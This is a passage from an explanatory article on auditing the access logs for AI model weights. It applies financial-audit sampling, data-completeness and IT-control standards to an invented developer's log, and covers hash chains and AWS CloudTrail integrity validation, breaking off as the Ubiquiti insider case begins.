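Schneider Downs regards tracing in both directions as a last resort because it takes so long. Time is less of an obstacle with electronic logs, because software can match every event instead of a sample if the reviewer can obtain the source records.

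The meaning of a match depends on the source the auditor uses. *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-Generated Reports*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes comparisons with the system's own database and with information from outside the system, which it treats as the better source. Access logs often have no separate source document, and GAO notes that in that case auditors may have to rely more on other tests and on the system's controls.

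Schneider Downs also suggests processing a sample transaction and checking how it appears in the report. For model weights, the reviewer could ask an approved engineer to read a weight file at an agreed minute. The reviewer would then look for that event in a new export. If it is missing, either the system did not record it or the export left it out. If it is there, the reviewer knows that the system can record and export that kind of access, but not that it does so on every server.

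### Looking for gaps and securing the file

Some tests require only the exported file. GAO's examples include looking for missing dates, dates outside the period, duplicate records, and unexpected spikes or dips. If the source system numbers events consecutively, the auditor can also look for missing numbers.

These checks can reveal a day without records or a block of deleted rows. A gap is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that records were left out, because a quiet Sunday may have had no accesses. Numbers may also be missing because the system uses one sequence for several models and the export covers only one. If the system gives events random identifiers, there is no sequence to check. Even with a sequence, the auditor can't detect rows missing from the end without knowing where it should have ended.

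The auditor also has to check that the file does not change after the export. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If the auditor calculates a hash while watching the export and again on receiving the file, matching hashes show that the file did not change in between, but not that it was complete and accurate when exported.

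Auditors can damage data themselves. AUASB's *Integrity of data obtained for the purpose of an audit* (2021), a bulletin by the board's staff, warns about deleted identifiers, shifted columns and American dates wrongly converted to Australian ones. An access on August 9, written 8/9 in the American style, could become September 8. If an engineer's approval expired on August 31, this error would make a permitted access look like a violation. The bulletin recommends restricting access to the stored data and comparing the converted version with the original. It also suggests that auditors collect data directly, if the client allows it, instead of relying on the client to export it.

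### The invented export with 31,000 rows

Suppose the invented developer's first export has 31,000 rows. The reviewer asks for the query and receives this:

```sql
SELECT event_number, event_time, account, action, weight_file, result
FROM   weight_access_log
WHERE  model = 'Model A'
  AND  account_type = 'human'
  AND  event_time >= '2026-07-01'
  AND  event_time <= '2026-09-30'
```

The condition `account_type = 'human'` kept only human users and removed 18,400 rows for service accounts, which programs use for jobs such as making backups. These rows belong in the log because a person who obtains a service account's password or key can use the account to copy the weights. The employee may have thought that the reviewer cared only about people.

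The last line contains a less obvious mistake. This database reads a date without a time as midnight at the start of that day. The query therefore stops as September 30 begins, and it dropped another 600 rows. (In this invented example no program accessed the weights on September 30, so the two groups of missing rows do not overlap.)

To correct the query, the employee deletes the condition on account type and changes the last line to `event_time < '2026-10-01'`. The new export has 31,000 + 18,400 + 600 = 50,000 rows.

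The table shows what each procedure would find in the first export. In this example, the hypothetical source system numbered the quarter's accesses from 1 to 50,000, and the first export ends at number 49,400.

| Procedure | Filter (18,400 rows missing) | End date (600 rows missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Learn where the data come from | Misses it, since the source is correct | Misses it |
| Read the query | Finds it | Finds it if the reviewer knows how the database reads dates |
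| Watch the export | Finds it if the reviewer checks the settings | Easy to miss, since the date looks right |
| Rerun the same query | Misses it, with 31,000 rows again | Misses it |
| Compare the file with the count on the export screen | Misses it, since both are 31,000 | Misses it |
| Compare the file with a full count from the source | Finds it, especially in a count by account type | Finds it, especially in a count by day |
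| Trace rows from the file to the source | Misses it, since all 31,000 rows match | Misses it |
| Trace events from the source to the file | Almost certainly finds it | May miss it with a small sample |
| Look for missing event numbers | Finds 18,400 gaps between 1 and 49,400 | Misses it, since the missing numbers follow the last row |
| Look for missing dates | Misses it, since people accessed the weights every day | Finds no rows for September 30 |
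| Compare hashes | Misses it | Misses it |

The rerun, the count on the export screen and the hashes would all match the faulty file, so a reviewer who performed only these tests could fail to notice that 38% of the events are missing.

Sampling would probably reveal the filter but not the end date. The missing rows from September 30 make up only 1.2% of the 50,000 events, so a random sample of 25 source events has about a one in four chance of including at least one of them. Counting events by day would reveal the missing rows immediately.

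The full count is 19,000 higher than the number of rows in the file, and the reviewer also has to explain the whole difference. A reviewer who only had the filter removed would receive 49,400 rows, close enough to 50,000 to be mistaken for a rounding difference. Armanino advises rechecking the procedures, including the parameters, if a difference remains unexplained. In this invented case, that would lead the reviewer to the last day of September. The corrected export is a new file, so the reviewer has to repeat the count and the other tests on it.

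### What the source system did not record

The AUASB bulletin distinguishes the integrity of data from its reliability. Data has integrity if it matches its source. To establish reliability, the auditor also needs evidence that the information is accurate and complete. In the bulletin's example, an auditor extracts inventory data that exactly matches the client's system. The auditor then checks a sample of purchase dates against the original documents and finds that some are wrong, because the extraction copied errors already in the system.

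An access log may itself be missing events, for instance because a cloud customer isn't logging reads. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail's ongoing logs omit data events, including reads of files in S3, by default. Customers can turn on data event logging for an extra charge, and can limit it to certain files or to writes.

Some providers do not guarantee a complete log, even when logging is on. According to AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*, S3's server access logs are not "a complete accounting of all requests". Records may arrive late, and in rare cases they are lost or duplicated. S3 may also miss some requests in the first hour after a customer turns logging on.

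Even a perfect export would reproduce any gaps of this kind.

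## Choosing the population and the size of the sample

Once the reviewer has a correct export, they choose which record to pick events from and how many to pick. The choice of record matters more because it determines which errors the test can find, and even a large sample from the wrong record can miss them.

### Which record to start from

Auditors call this choice the direction of testing. As in the bank-feed example, testing from the company's own record can expose false entries, and testing from an independent record can expose missing ones. Testing from the access log can also reveal accesses that nobody approved.

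GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide to auditing US government agencies, gives an example of each direction. To test whether recorded expenses are real, the auditor picks expenses from the ledger and examines the invoices behind them. Starting from the invoices would be wrong because a fictitious expense may have no invoice. To test whether recorded revenue is complete, the auditor picks shipments from a shipping log and checks that each one led to a recorded sale.

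The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling, explains that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. It also requires that every item in the population have an opportunity to be selected, which an event missing from the log doesn't have. In the invented example, the log has no row for the contractor's copy on August 14, so the reviewer can't select that copy from the log, whether they pick 59 rows or all 49,999.

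When auditors watch a company count its stock, they test the count in both directions. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, an older British and Irish version of the international standard, describes how they pick items from the count sheets and look for them in the warehouse, then pick items in the warehouse and look for them on the sheets. The goods serve as the independent record. Reading a file leaves no physical object to check the log against, so the reviewer of an access log has to find another system that recorded the same events.

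That system's record must be fairly complete. GAO tells auditors to choose a source likely to contain all the items they expect to find in the accounts, and the shipping log in its example is one the auditor believes is "reasonably complete". A dashboard that takes its figures from the access log would not meet this requirement because it would omit any events that the log omits. A network company's list of large transfers is more independent, but it would not include the transfers of a thief who copied the weights in small pieces over several weeks. A test that starts from this list therefore supports a conclusion only about large transfers.

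Auditors also look for later consequences of unrecorded events. To find debts missing from the year-end financial statements, they examine payments made after year-end, because paying an unrecorded debt often reveals it. A reviewer could similarly look for copies of the weights on servers. Some account must have put each copy there, and if it did so during the period, the log should have a row for it.

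### Lists that leave out the failures

Some lists omit the cases that would fail the test. Moschella illustrates this with the SOC 2 test of whether departing employees lost their access on time. The personnel department raises a ticket to tell the IT team about each departure. The company could take the list of departures it gives the auditor from either the payroll system or the ticketing system.

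A list from the ticketing system contains only the departures for which somebody raised a ticket. If the personnel department forgets to raise one, the IT team doesn't learn that the employee has left, the account stays open, and the departure is missing from the list. The auditor can't select these failures, which are the worst ones, so the test is biased toward passing. The payroll system stops paying the employee whether or not anyone raises a ticket, so a list from payroll can reveal the departure.

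Suppose that 40 people left a company during the year, but the company raised tickets to close the accounts of only 36. The IT team closed those 36 accounts on time, while the other four people, 10% of those who left, still have access. An auditor who works from payroll will find these four, but one who works from the tickets will miss them, even after checking every ticket.

Moschella calls payroll "freer of bias" rather than free of it, which is sensible because a company's payroll omits contractors paid by an agency. The auditor needs another list for them.

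The same problem affects access to model weights. Suppose the developer gives the reviewer a list of 300 approved requests for access to the weights between July and September. The reviewer picks 59 and finds that a manager signed each one before access was granted. This is good evidence about how the developer handles requests, but a person who obtained access without asking is not on the list. To find that person, the reviewer has to sample from the accesses themselves and look for an approval for each one.

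| Where the reviewer picks events (invented example) | Where the reviewer looks for them | What the test can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved requests | Managers' signatures | Requests without a proper signature | Access that nobody requested |
| The access log | Approved requests | Recorded access that nobody approved | Access missing from the log |
| A network company's list of large transfers | The access log | Large transfers missing from the log | Unlogged access without a large transfer |

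Changes in people's permissions are another difficult population. According to Moschella, many systems can't list the changes made during a year, including Microsoft's widely used Active Directory. Companies without an extra tool generally produce a report of current permissions at intervals, usually weekly, and work out the changes from those reports. An account that gained access to the weights on a Tuesday and lost it on Thursday could be missing from both the reports before and after, although two days may be plenty of time to copy them.

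The population is much easier to establish for a control that runs on a fixed schedule, because it comes from the calendar. If a manager at the invented developer must check the list of authorized people every week, the auditor knows how many checks there should have been and can ask for the evidence from any week, so the developer can't hide a skipped check by leaving it off a list of completed checks.

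### How auditors decide how many items to test

Suppose a fraction *p* of the rows in a log would fail the reviewer's test, for example because nobody approved the access. A row picked at random then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such rows all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A larger sample therefore makes the reviewer less likely to miss every failure.

The auditor first sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of failures that he or she could accept. The sample should be large enough that, if the true rate were that high, a sample without failures would be unlikely. For 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%:

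(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With a tolerable rate of 5%, 58 rows are just too few, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, the answer is 59.

If at least 5% of the rows were bad, a random sample of 59 would include one or more of them at least 95% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the rows are bad. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that every row is good. In the invented log of 50,000 rows, 2,000 unapproved accesses would be 4% of the rows, which is within the tolerable rate of 5%, and about 9% of samples of 59 would contain none of them.

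A lower tolerable rate requires a much larger sample:

| Tolerable rate | Rows to test, if none fail (95% confidence) | The same rate in the invented log of 50,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5,000 rows |
| 5% | 59 | 2,500 rows |
| 1% | 299 | 500 rows |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 rows |

The PCAOB does not prescribe a sample size. Under its sampling standard, auditors should consider the tolerable failure rate, the rate they expect to find, and the risk they can accept of relying too much on a control. In its example, an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no failures may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. The AICPA's table, as reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, is consistent with this example. With no failures, the highest plausible rate is 4.9% for a sample of 60 and 5.4% for a sample of 55.

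GAO lists a minimum sample of 58 items for a 5% tolerable rate at 95% confidence, although the formula gives 94.9% before rounding. When testing financial controls, its auditors generally use 90% confidence and 45 items, because they also learn about the controls from other work. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large audit firms and calculated that their policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items for tests of controls. The smallest sample corresponds to a 10% tolerable rate and 90% confidence. The survey is more than ten years old, so the firms may have changed their policies since then.

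The size of the population has almost no effect on these numbers unless the population is very small. A reviewer would need 59 rows for the invented log of 50,000 rows and for one of 5 million, because the formula uses the failure rate, not the number of failures. In the larger log, however, a 5% failure rate would mean 250,000 bad rows.

The formula also assumes random selection. Five of the six firms in the survey allowed "haphazard" selection, in which an auditor picks items by hand without following a pattern. Christensen and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors struggle to do this without bias. Reviewers have little reason to use it on an electronic log, since a spreadsheet can select rows at random.

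A random sample represents only the list it came from. GAO gives the example of an auditor who samples documents from file drawers, which is valid only if the auditor has established that the drawers contain everything. If the reviewer in the invented example had sampled the faulty first export, the result would have applied to its 31,000 rows but not to the 19,000 that were missing.

Combining several sites into one population can hide weak controls at one of them. Suppose 45,000 of the invented log's rows come from the developer's main site and 5,000 from a smaller site with its own administrators. A random sample of 59 would include only about six rows from the smaller site. GAO tells auditors to consider whether sites follow the same controls and whether local staff can change those controls. If the sites are separate populations, each needs its own sample, so the reviewer would test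 59 rows from each site, or 118 in total.

### What happens when an item fails

The sizes above assume that no sampled item fails. If one of 60 items fails, the highest plausible failure rate in the AICPA table rises from 4.9% to 7.7%, so the sample no longer supports a 5% limit. An item can also fail because evidence is missing. If the developer can't find the approval for a selected access, and no other test can show whether it was approved, the auditor ordinarily counts that access as a failure.

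An auditor who finds a failure may want to test more items in the hope that the rest will pass. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed said their auditors could double the sample and still rely on the control if they found no more failures. Another firm usually doesn't do this because it expects to find more failures. GAO wants auditors to consult a sampling specialist before adding items, and warns against using its standard tables to evaluate the enlarged sample.

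GAO's caution is justified, although it changes the numbers only slightly. Suppose 5% of the rows are bad, and an auditor who finds exactly one failure in 59 rows tests another 59. The chance of wrongly accepting the control rises from 4.8% to about 5.6%. For model weights, the kind of failure matters more. A manager who signed a request a day late and a stranger who copied the weights would each count as one failure in 59. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider what caused a failure, and notes that a deliberate irregularity ordinarily has wider implications than a mistake.

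### Three calculations

Suppose that exactly one of the 50,000 rows in the invented log records an illicit copy of the weights, and that the reviewer would recognize it on sight. A random sample of 59 rows has about a 0.12% chance (59 ÷ 50,000) of including it. A reviewer who found nothing illicit in the sample could still correctly report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the accesses were illicit.

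To have a 95% chance of including this row, the reviewer must test 95% of the log, or 47,500 rows. The earlier formula gives about 150,000 rows, three times as many as the invented log contains, because it assumes that the reviewer puts each row back before picking the next and so could pick the same row repeatedly. This assumption makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of the population.

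The odds are much better in the other direction if the reviewer has a suitable independent record. Suppose the network company's list shows 400 large transfers of the invented model's weights, and eight of them are missing from the developer's log. The reviewer picks 59 of the 400 at random and looks for each in the log. The probability that all eight missing transfers are among the 341 that the reviewer did not pick is:

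(341 ÷ 400) × (340 ÷ 399) × … × (334 ÷ 393) ≈ 0.28

The reviewer therefore has about a 72% chance of finding at least one missing transfer. Finding one would show that the log is incomplete and give the reviewer a reason to check the other 341 transfers. A 95% chance would require a sample of 124. If none of the 59 sampled transfers were missing from the log, the reviewer could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 18 of the 400 were missing.

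An auditor has little reason to sample when there are only 400 events. A program could compare the whole list with the log, as long as the two records identify events in a way it can match. Sampling makes more sense if a person has to investigate each transfer by hand.

### When a single event is the whole loss

Financial auditors can accept some errors because they are looking for material errors, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who use the accounts. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an account has a balance of $1 million, the auditor could tolerate errors totaling $50,000, and the sample suggests a total of about $10,000. The auditor may be reasonably assured that the true total is below $50,000, and the accounts can still be fairly presented even though they are slightly wrong.

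The 5% tolerable rate used above is for failures to follow a control, which are often harmless. The PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper and correctly recorded. Similarly, an engineer who forgot to renew an approval before reading the weights has broken a rule, but may have had a legitimate reason to read them.

A company that overpays a supplier by $100 loses $100, but a single complete copy of the weights gives a thief everything in the file. The developer then loses most of the weights' value, even if the other 49,999 accesses were legitimate. The tolerable number of stolen copies is therefore zero or very close to it, and a small sample can't show that the actual number is that low.

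Auditors can still use a sample of 59 to test whether the developer's staff usually obtain approval before accessing the weights, but it is almost useless for detecting theft. A developer that announced "independent testing found no exceptions" might be accurately describing the test of approvals, while many readers took it to mean that no one had stolen the weights.

Audit standards allow for cases like this. According to the PCAOB, auditors accept the uncertainty of sampling because examining everything would cost too much compared with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the cost doesn't justify the uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". Auditors should also individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling.

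A financial audit can also involve a small secret that protects something valuable. An inspection report on the accounting firm KPMG (PCAOB, 2026) describes a company that held assets for its customers. Access to the assets required passwords stored on mobile devices, and the company kept recovery information in case the devices became inaccessible. Anyone who copied that information could presumably have accessed the assets.

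KPMG tested a control over who could access the recovery information. According to the inspectors, KPMG did not test any controls over the accuracy and completeness of the reports that the company's staff used to carry out that control. An auditor who relied on a manager's signed access lists without testing whether they were complete would make the same mistake. The inspectors did not say that anyone had misused the information.

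### Testing every row, or the riskiest rows

Because an access log is electronic, the reviewer may not need to sample it. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for auditing information systems, says automated tools make it possible to test every item in a population. The PCAOB also gives automation as a reason to examine all items. In the invented example, a program could compare each of the 50,000 rows with a list of approved accounts and the start and end dates of each approval, and flag every row outside those dates, including a single illicit one.

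A reviewer then has to investigate the flagged rows. If 1% of the rows in the invented log failed to match, the reviewer would have 500 to explain, and most might come from misspelled names or late paperwork. The program can also produce wrong results. GAO requires a technical review to verify that the tool suits the task and that its results are complete and accurate.

Even a program that works perfectly finds only the problems its rules cover. If a colleague used an approved engineer's password, the row would match the approval and pass. This is an example of what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, the risk of a wrong conclusion for reasons other than testing too few items. Testing all 50,000 rows instead of a sample of 59 eliminates the sampling risk, but the test would still miss the borrowed password.

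The reviewer could instead focus on the rows most likely to record a theft. These might include copies rather than reads, and accesses by log administrators, by people who resigned soon afterward, or by accounts that had never accessed the weights before. A person can investigate these cases more thoroughly than a program can, for example by asking an engineer why they made a copy and checking whether it is where they say it is.

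Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can't project the results of such a targeted test from the selected rows to the rest of the population. The test also depends on the reviewer's idea of what a theft looks like, so it might miss a thief who used a familiar account during working hours.

GAO allows auditors to test all the items of most concern and sample the rest. If the invented log had 120 rows for copies, the reviewer could investigate all of them and randomly sample 59 of the other 49,880. For weights, it would probably be better to also run the program over every row, since this takes little extra work once the program exists.

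None of these methods can find an event that is missing from the log, such as the contractor's copy on August 14 in the invented example. The PCAOB gives a similar example of nonsampling risk. When an auditor asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books, their answers can't be relied on to reveal debts the company never recorded, however many customers reply.

A reviewer who tests the whole log therefore also needs to test from an independent record to the log. If the contractor's copy was one of the network company's 400 large transfers, comparing the full list of those transfers with the log would reveal it. If the contractor copied the file in pieces too small to appear on that list, the reviewer would need a different record.

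## Controls over the logging system itself

Auditors can test the controls over the system that produces the log instead of repeating all the tests described so far for every new export. This is the other option that the PCAOB allows under AS 1105. These controls also help auditors determine whether anyone deleted or changed records before the export, which they can rarely tell from the file alone.

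*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing a company's internal controls, ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. Asking staff gives the least, followed by watching the control operate, inspecting documents, and independently repeating the control. Auditors have to test the control itself because finding no errors in the data doesn't prove that it works. If the reviewer in the invented example matches all 400 large transfers to the developer's log, that is good evidence about those transfers, but a log administrator may still have been able to delete any row.

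Most controls over a logging system are IT general controls. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers, explains that these controls keep automated processes working and protect the system's data, but don't catch errors directly. KPMG divides a system into four layers: the application, the database, the operating system and the network. Someone blocked at one layer may get in through another. In KPMG's example, the "root" account on a Unix operating system can change a company's file of suppliers directly, bypassing the accounting application's security. Similarly, a database administrator might be able to delete rows from an access log with one command, even if the program engineers use to view the log has no delete button.

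### What the auditor tests

The company should give log administration powers only to people who need them for their jobs, remove the powers when those jobs change, and check the list of administrators regularly. To test this, the reviewer compares the administrators in each layer with their job descriptions and approvals. KPMG warns that companies often review access badly. The list they check may be incomplete, people may review their own access, and the company may not investigate whether someone with too much access used it.

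That last omission matters most for a log. Suppose a check in September finds that an engineer at the invented developer has been a log administrator by mistake since July. Removing the engineer's powers protects the log from then on. To rely on the log for the earlier months, the reviewer needs a record of what the engineer did with those powers that the engineer could not alter. Without one, the reviewer can't rely on the controls for those months and has to compare the log with independent records.

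Someone other than the requester should approve each change to the logging settings, and staff should test it before it takes effect. The reviewer should pick changes from the system's own history and check whether each was approved, because a list of approved changes leaves out the unapproved ones. In the invented example, the history might show 14 changes during the 92 days, 13 of them approved. The unapproved change turned off the logging of reads and copies on one server from August 11 to 15. The reviewer would have to treat that server as unlogged for those days, which include August 14, the date of the contractor's copy. If the history of changes were unreliable, the reviewer could not assume the gap was limited to one server or one week.

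Log records also have to reach the central store. According to BDO, a common difficulty with company reports is that transfers fail or load only part of the data, with no clear evidence that anyone fixed the problem. As a control, the company can monitor the transfers, raise an alert when one fails, and resend the missing records. The reviewer can pick past failures and check that the records eventually arrived, or ask staff to disconnect a test server and see whether an alert follows. If nobody monitors the transfers, a server that has stopped sending records looks the same as an idle one. The reviewer would then have to compare the number of records on each server with the number in the central store.

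Computer clocks drift, so companies usually have their machines correct them automatically against a common time source. The reviewer can check several machines' clocks against a reliable one, and inspect the record of past corrections, since a check made in October reveals little about whether the clocks were right in August. A clock fault usually leaves events in the stored log but makes them harder to match with other records. The reviewer can correct the times if a server's clock was always 30 minutes fast. But if the error varied and nobody recorded it, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether an engineer read the weights before or after an approval expired.

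The company should keep log records for longer than any review will need them, and few people should be able to shorten the retention period. The reviewer inspects the current retention setting and every change to it, because somebody could shorten the period to 30 days, wait for the system to erase older records, and then restore the original setting. If the system has erased records, the reviewer can't rely on the log for the time they covered unless another copy survives.

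Backups give the reviewer a second copy of the log. KPMG notes that backup and recovery may have no effect on the reliability of a company's financial data. They probably matter more for an access log, because a backup can show that entries were deleted as well as restore them. The reviewer can ask staff to restore one day's log from the backup and compare it with the live version. If the restoration fails, the live log may still be correct, but the reviewer has lost a way to check it. Even a backup that restores perfectly is a poor check if the administrators who can edit the live log can also edit the backup.

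Under AS 2201, auditors judge the severity of a weakness in any of these controls by the errors it could reasonably have allowed, whether or not any occurred. A developer therefore can't dismiss an open administrator account just because nobody is known to have misused it.

The date of a repair also matters. An auditor's opinion on a US company's internal controls describes them at the end of the financial year. KPMG explains that a company that finds a weakness halfway through the year can fix it and have no weakness to report at year-end. But an auditor who wants to rely on controls when auditing the accounts needs evidence that they worked for the entire period of reliance. A reviewer of an access log needs the same evidence for the period under review. If the invented developer closed a gap in its logging on August 20, its log for July would still be unreliable, even though its controls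 were good on September 30.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing powers so that no one person can both do something wrong and hide it. For example, a bookkeeper who can pay suppliers should not also check the payments against the bank statement. For model weights, people who can read the files should not be able to alter the record of who read them. An engineer who steals the weights will then leave evidence in a log that only its administrators can alter, and those administrators have no theft of their own to hide because they cannot access the weights.

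The PCAOB's standard on identifying risks, *AS 2110*, warns that IT staff may gain more access than their duties require, which breaks down the separation of duties. KPMG says weak control over system administrators is a recurring cause of adverse findings about companies' internal controls, partly because one administrator can affect so many systems.

The reviewer can test the separation by comparing the list of accounts that can read the weights with the list of accounts that can administer the log. Suppose the invented developer has 140 accounts on the first list, 12 on the second, and two on both. The reviewer would investigate what those two accounts did during the 92 days. The reviewer also has to match accounts to people, because comparing account names would miss an engineer who reads the weights from an ordinary account and administers the log from a separate one.

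Indirect powers are easier to overlook. A person who manages passwords and permissions may have access to neither the weights nor the log, but could grant themselves access to both. A person who can reset a log administrator's password could also use that administrator's account. The reviewer therefore has to check who could obtain each power, as well as who has it now.

A small company may not have enough technical staff to divide the work. AS 2201 lets such companies use other controls if the auditor finds them effective. For instance, a small developer with only one system administrator could send a copy of every log record to an outside firm as the record is created, so that the administrator could not erase every copy.

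### Who checks the list of administrators?

The developer also produces the list of log administrators. If it leaves a name off, the reviewer will not test that person's approval or check whether that person can read the weights. Testing the controls over the log therefore seems to require a reliable report, but that report's reliability depends on other controls, and testing those requires another report.

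PCAOB staff expect auditors to test the controls over such a list, as they do with the access lists that managers sign. KPMG narrows this work to testing whether the list is a complete extract that nobody altered afterward. It doesn't ask for a separate test of whether each entry is right, because the manager's check covers that.

Auditors obtain some of the evidence themselves or from outside the company, so that they don't depend entirely on what the company gives them. In the invented example, the developer names 12 log administrators. The reviewer watches an employee query the live permissions and finds three more people who have the same access because they belong to a group called "platform operations". The reviewer then asks who can change that group's membership and learns of another four. In total, 19 people could alter the log or give themselves the access to do so.

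The reviewer could repeat the question for those four people, but the chain usually ends soon at a few accounts with complete control of a system, such as the main account that a company opens with its cloud provider. The reviewer can examine each account, including who knows the password and when somebody last used it. If the provider can confirm the permissions directly, the evidence no longer depends on the developer's query.

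The reviewer can also test the list by choosing an employee who is not on it and asking that person to try to shorten the retention period of a harmless test log. If the system allows the change, the list is wrong. If the system refuses, the reviewer has learned only that this account lacked permission on that day.

A list of administrators made in October may omit someone who was an administrator only in August. The reviewer needs the history of permissions, which many systems can't produce. Earlier copies of the list, backups and the cloud provider's records may fill some of the gap. Auditors aim for reasonable assurance rather than certainty, so they eventually have to decide that the remaining chance of a hidden administrator is small enough. For model weights, they should probably do more checking before deciding this than they would in an ordinary audit.

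### Carrying an earlier test forward

Testing controls can also save work on later reports. A program that nobody has changed should handle the same data the same way it did last year, whereas a person may become careless or leave the company. AS 2201 therefore allows "benchmarking", in which an auditor tests an automated control thoroughly once and relies on that test in later years.

There are two main conditions. The general controls over program changes, program access and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the original test, which the standard calls the baseline. The standard refers to automated application controls, but the same reasoning fits report logic, since a stored query is also a program that produces the same kind of result until someone changes it.

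Suppose the reviewer in the invented example tested the corrected query in October, and the developer uses it again in January for the October-to-December log. The reviewer could compare the two versions in the developer's code repository, which stores each version of a program, and confirm that only the dates differ. If the change controls also worked, the reviewer would not have to retest the rest of the query. The reviewer would still have to check the new dates, because an employee chooses them for each run.

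A query can become wrong even if no one changes it. AS 2201 notes that an automated control may depend on other files, tables and settings. For example, a program that calculates interest needs a correct table of interest rates. The invented query for "Model A" would start to miss accesses if the developer added new servers in November and labeled the model differently there.

Under the standard, benchmarking best suits reports from programs that the auditor can identify clearly, that rarely change, and for which the company has a reliable record of when each version entered use. Software that the customer can't modify is a particularly good candidate. If an employee writes a new query for each reviewer, benchmarking works poorly because there is no stable program to compare. A developer that expects regular reviews would do better to store one query and control changes to it.

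Auditors also have to establish a new baseline periodically. Under the standard, they should consider how serious an error would be when deciding how often to do this. An error in a weight-access log could hide a theft, and recounting all the records takes little time. It therefore makes sense to rely on the earlier detailed reading of the query but recount the records for every export.

### Hash chains

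The controls described so far try to prevent people from altering a log. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. Instead of calculating one hash for a whole file, the software calculates a new value for each log entry from that entry and the previous value:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is the chain value after that entry, and H is the hash function. Each chain value depends on every earlier entry, so changing one entry changes all the chain values from that point on.

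As a simplified example, suppose H multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts at 5, and the first three entries are 12, 30 and 44. Later, someone changes the second entry from 30 to 31.

| Entry number | Original entry | Original chain value | Entry after the change | New chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 30 | 59 | 31 | 60 |
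| 3 | 44 | 57 | 44 | 64 |

A reviewer who had kept the original final value, 57, would see that the altered log produces 64. This toy function is easy to defeat, because changing the third entry to 37 would bring the final value back to 57. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different entries that give the same final value.

The chain gives little protection if the company holds all of it. An administrator who changes entry 20,000 of the invented log can recalculate the values for entries 20,000 to 50,000, and the new chain will be consistent. The change can be detected only if somebody outside the company's control holds one of the original values from entry 20,000 or later. The same applies if the administrator deletes the last 600 entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

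The developer could send the latest chain value to the reviewer at the end of each day. If someone altered the August 14 record a week later, the log would no longer produce the value the reviewer received on August 14. An administrator who altered the record before the developer sent the value would escape detection, so sending values more often leaves less time for undetected tampering. The reviewer also needs every entry in the chain, including those for other models, because a filtered export will not reproduce the values.

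Even a perfect chain can't show that the system recorded every event. In the invented example, if the system never recorded the contractor's copy, the chain would still run unbroken through the other 49,999 entries.

### CloudTrail's integrity validation

AWS offers a version of this method for CloudTrail. *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that the service calculates a SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivers. Every hour, it also delivers a "digest file" listing the past hour's log files and their hashes. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the digital signature of the previous one, which links the digests in a chain.

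AWS signs each digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The customer doesn't have the private key, so it can't rewrite a log file and produce a valid digest to match. The key serves the same purpose as the chain value that the outside reviewer keeps in the invented example. AWS delivers the digests to the customer's own storage, so the customer may still be able to delete them.

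An outside reviewer can validate the log files independently. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes how to write software that checks the signature on the newest digest, recalculates the hashes of the log files listed in it, and works backward through the earlier digests. The reviewer should get the public keys from AWS, because a developer that supplied them could sign forged digests and provide the matching public key.

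CloudTrail delivers a digest every hour, even when there was no activity, so missing digests are easy to notice. For the 92 days in the invented example, the reviewer should expect about 2,208 digests (92 × 24) for each geographic region. CloudTrail assigns log files to digests by delivery time, so an access shortly before midnight on September 30 may appear in a digest for October 1. The reviewer should therefore also ask for a few digests from after the end of the period.

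| What happens in the invented developer's account | What validation reveals |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a log file after delivery | The file no longer matches its hash |
| Someone deletes a log file | A digest lists a file that is missing |
| Someone deletes a digest | A later digest refers to one that is missing |
| The developer turns validation off for eight days | There are no digests for those days, and a new chain starts afterward |
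| The developer never turns on the logging of reads | Nothing, because all the delivered files are intact |
| A colleague borrows an approved engineer's password | Nothing, because the log correctly names the account |

A digest can be missing without tampering, because wrong permissions on the customer's storage or a fault in the service can prevent delivery, according to AWS. CloudTrail then tries to deliver it again, and the chain may look broken in the meantime. AWS's checking program reports any time range it cannot validate, and the reviewer then has to find the cause.

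Validation is also a setting, so the reviewer should examine changes to it. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, it is on by default for new logs that customers set up through the AWS website, but customers can turn it off. Turning it on only makes CloudTrail produce the digests. Somebody still has to check them, and a developer may have had validation on for years without ever doing so.

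### The Ubiquiti case

A US criminal case shows what can happen when the same person administers a system and its logs. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a technology company that prosecutors did not name but SecurityWeek identified as Ubiquiti. The US Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021) describes Sharp as the administrator of the company's AWS cloud systems.

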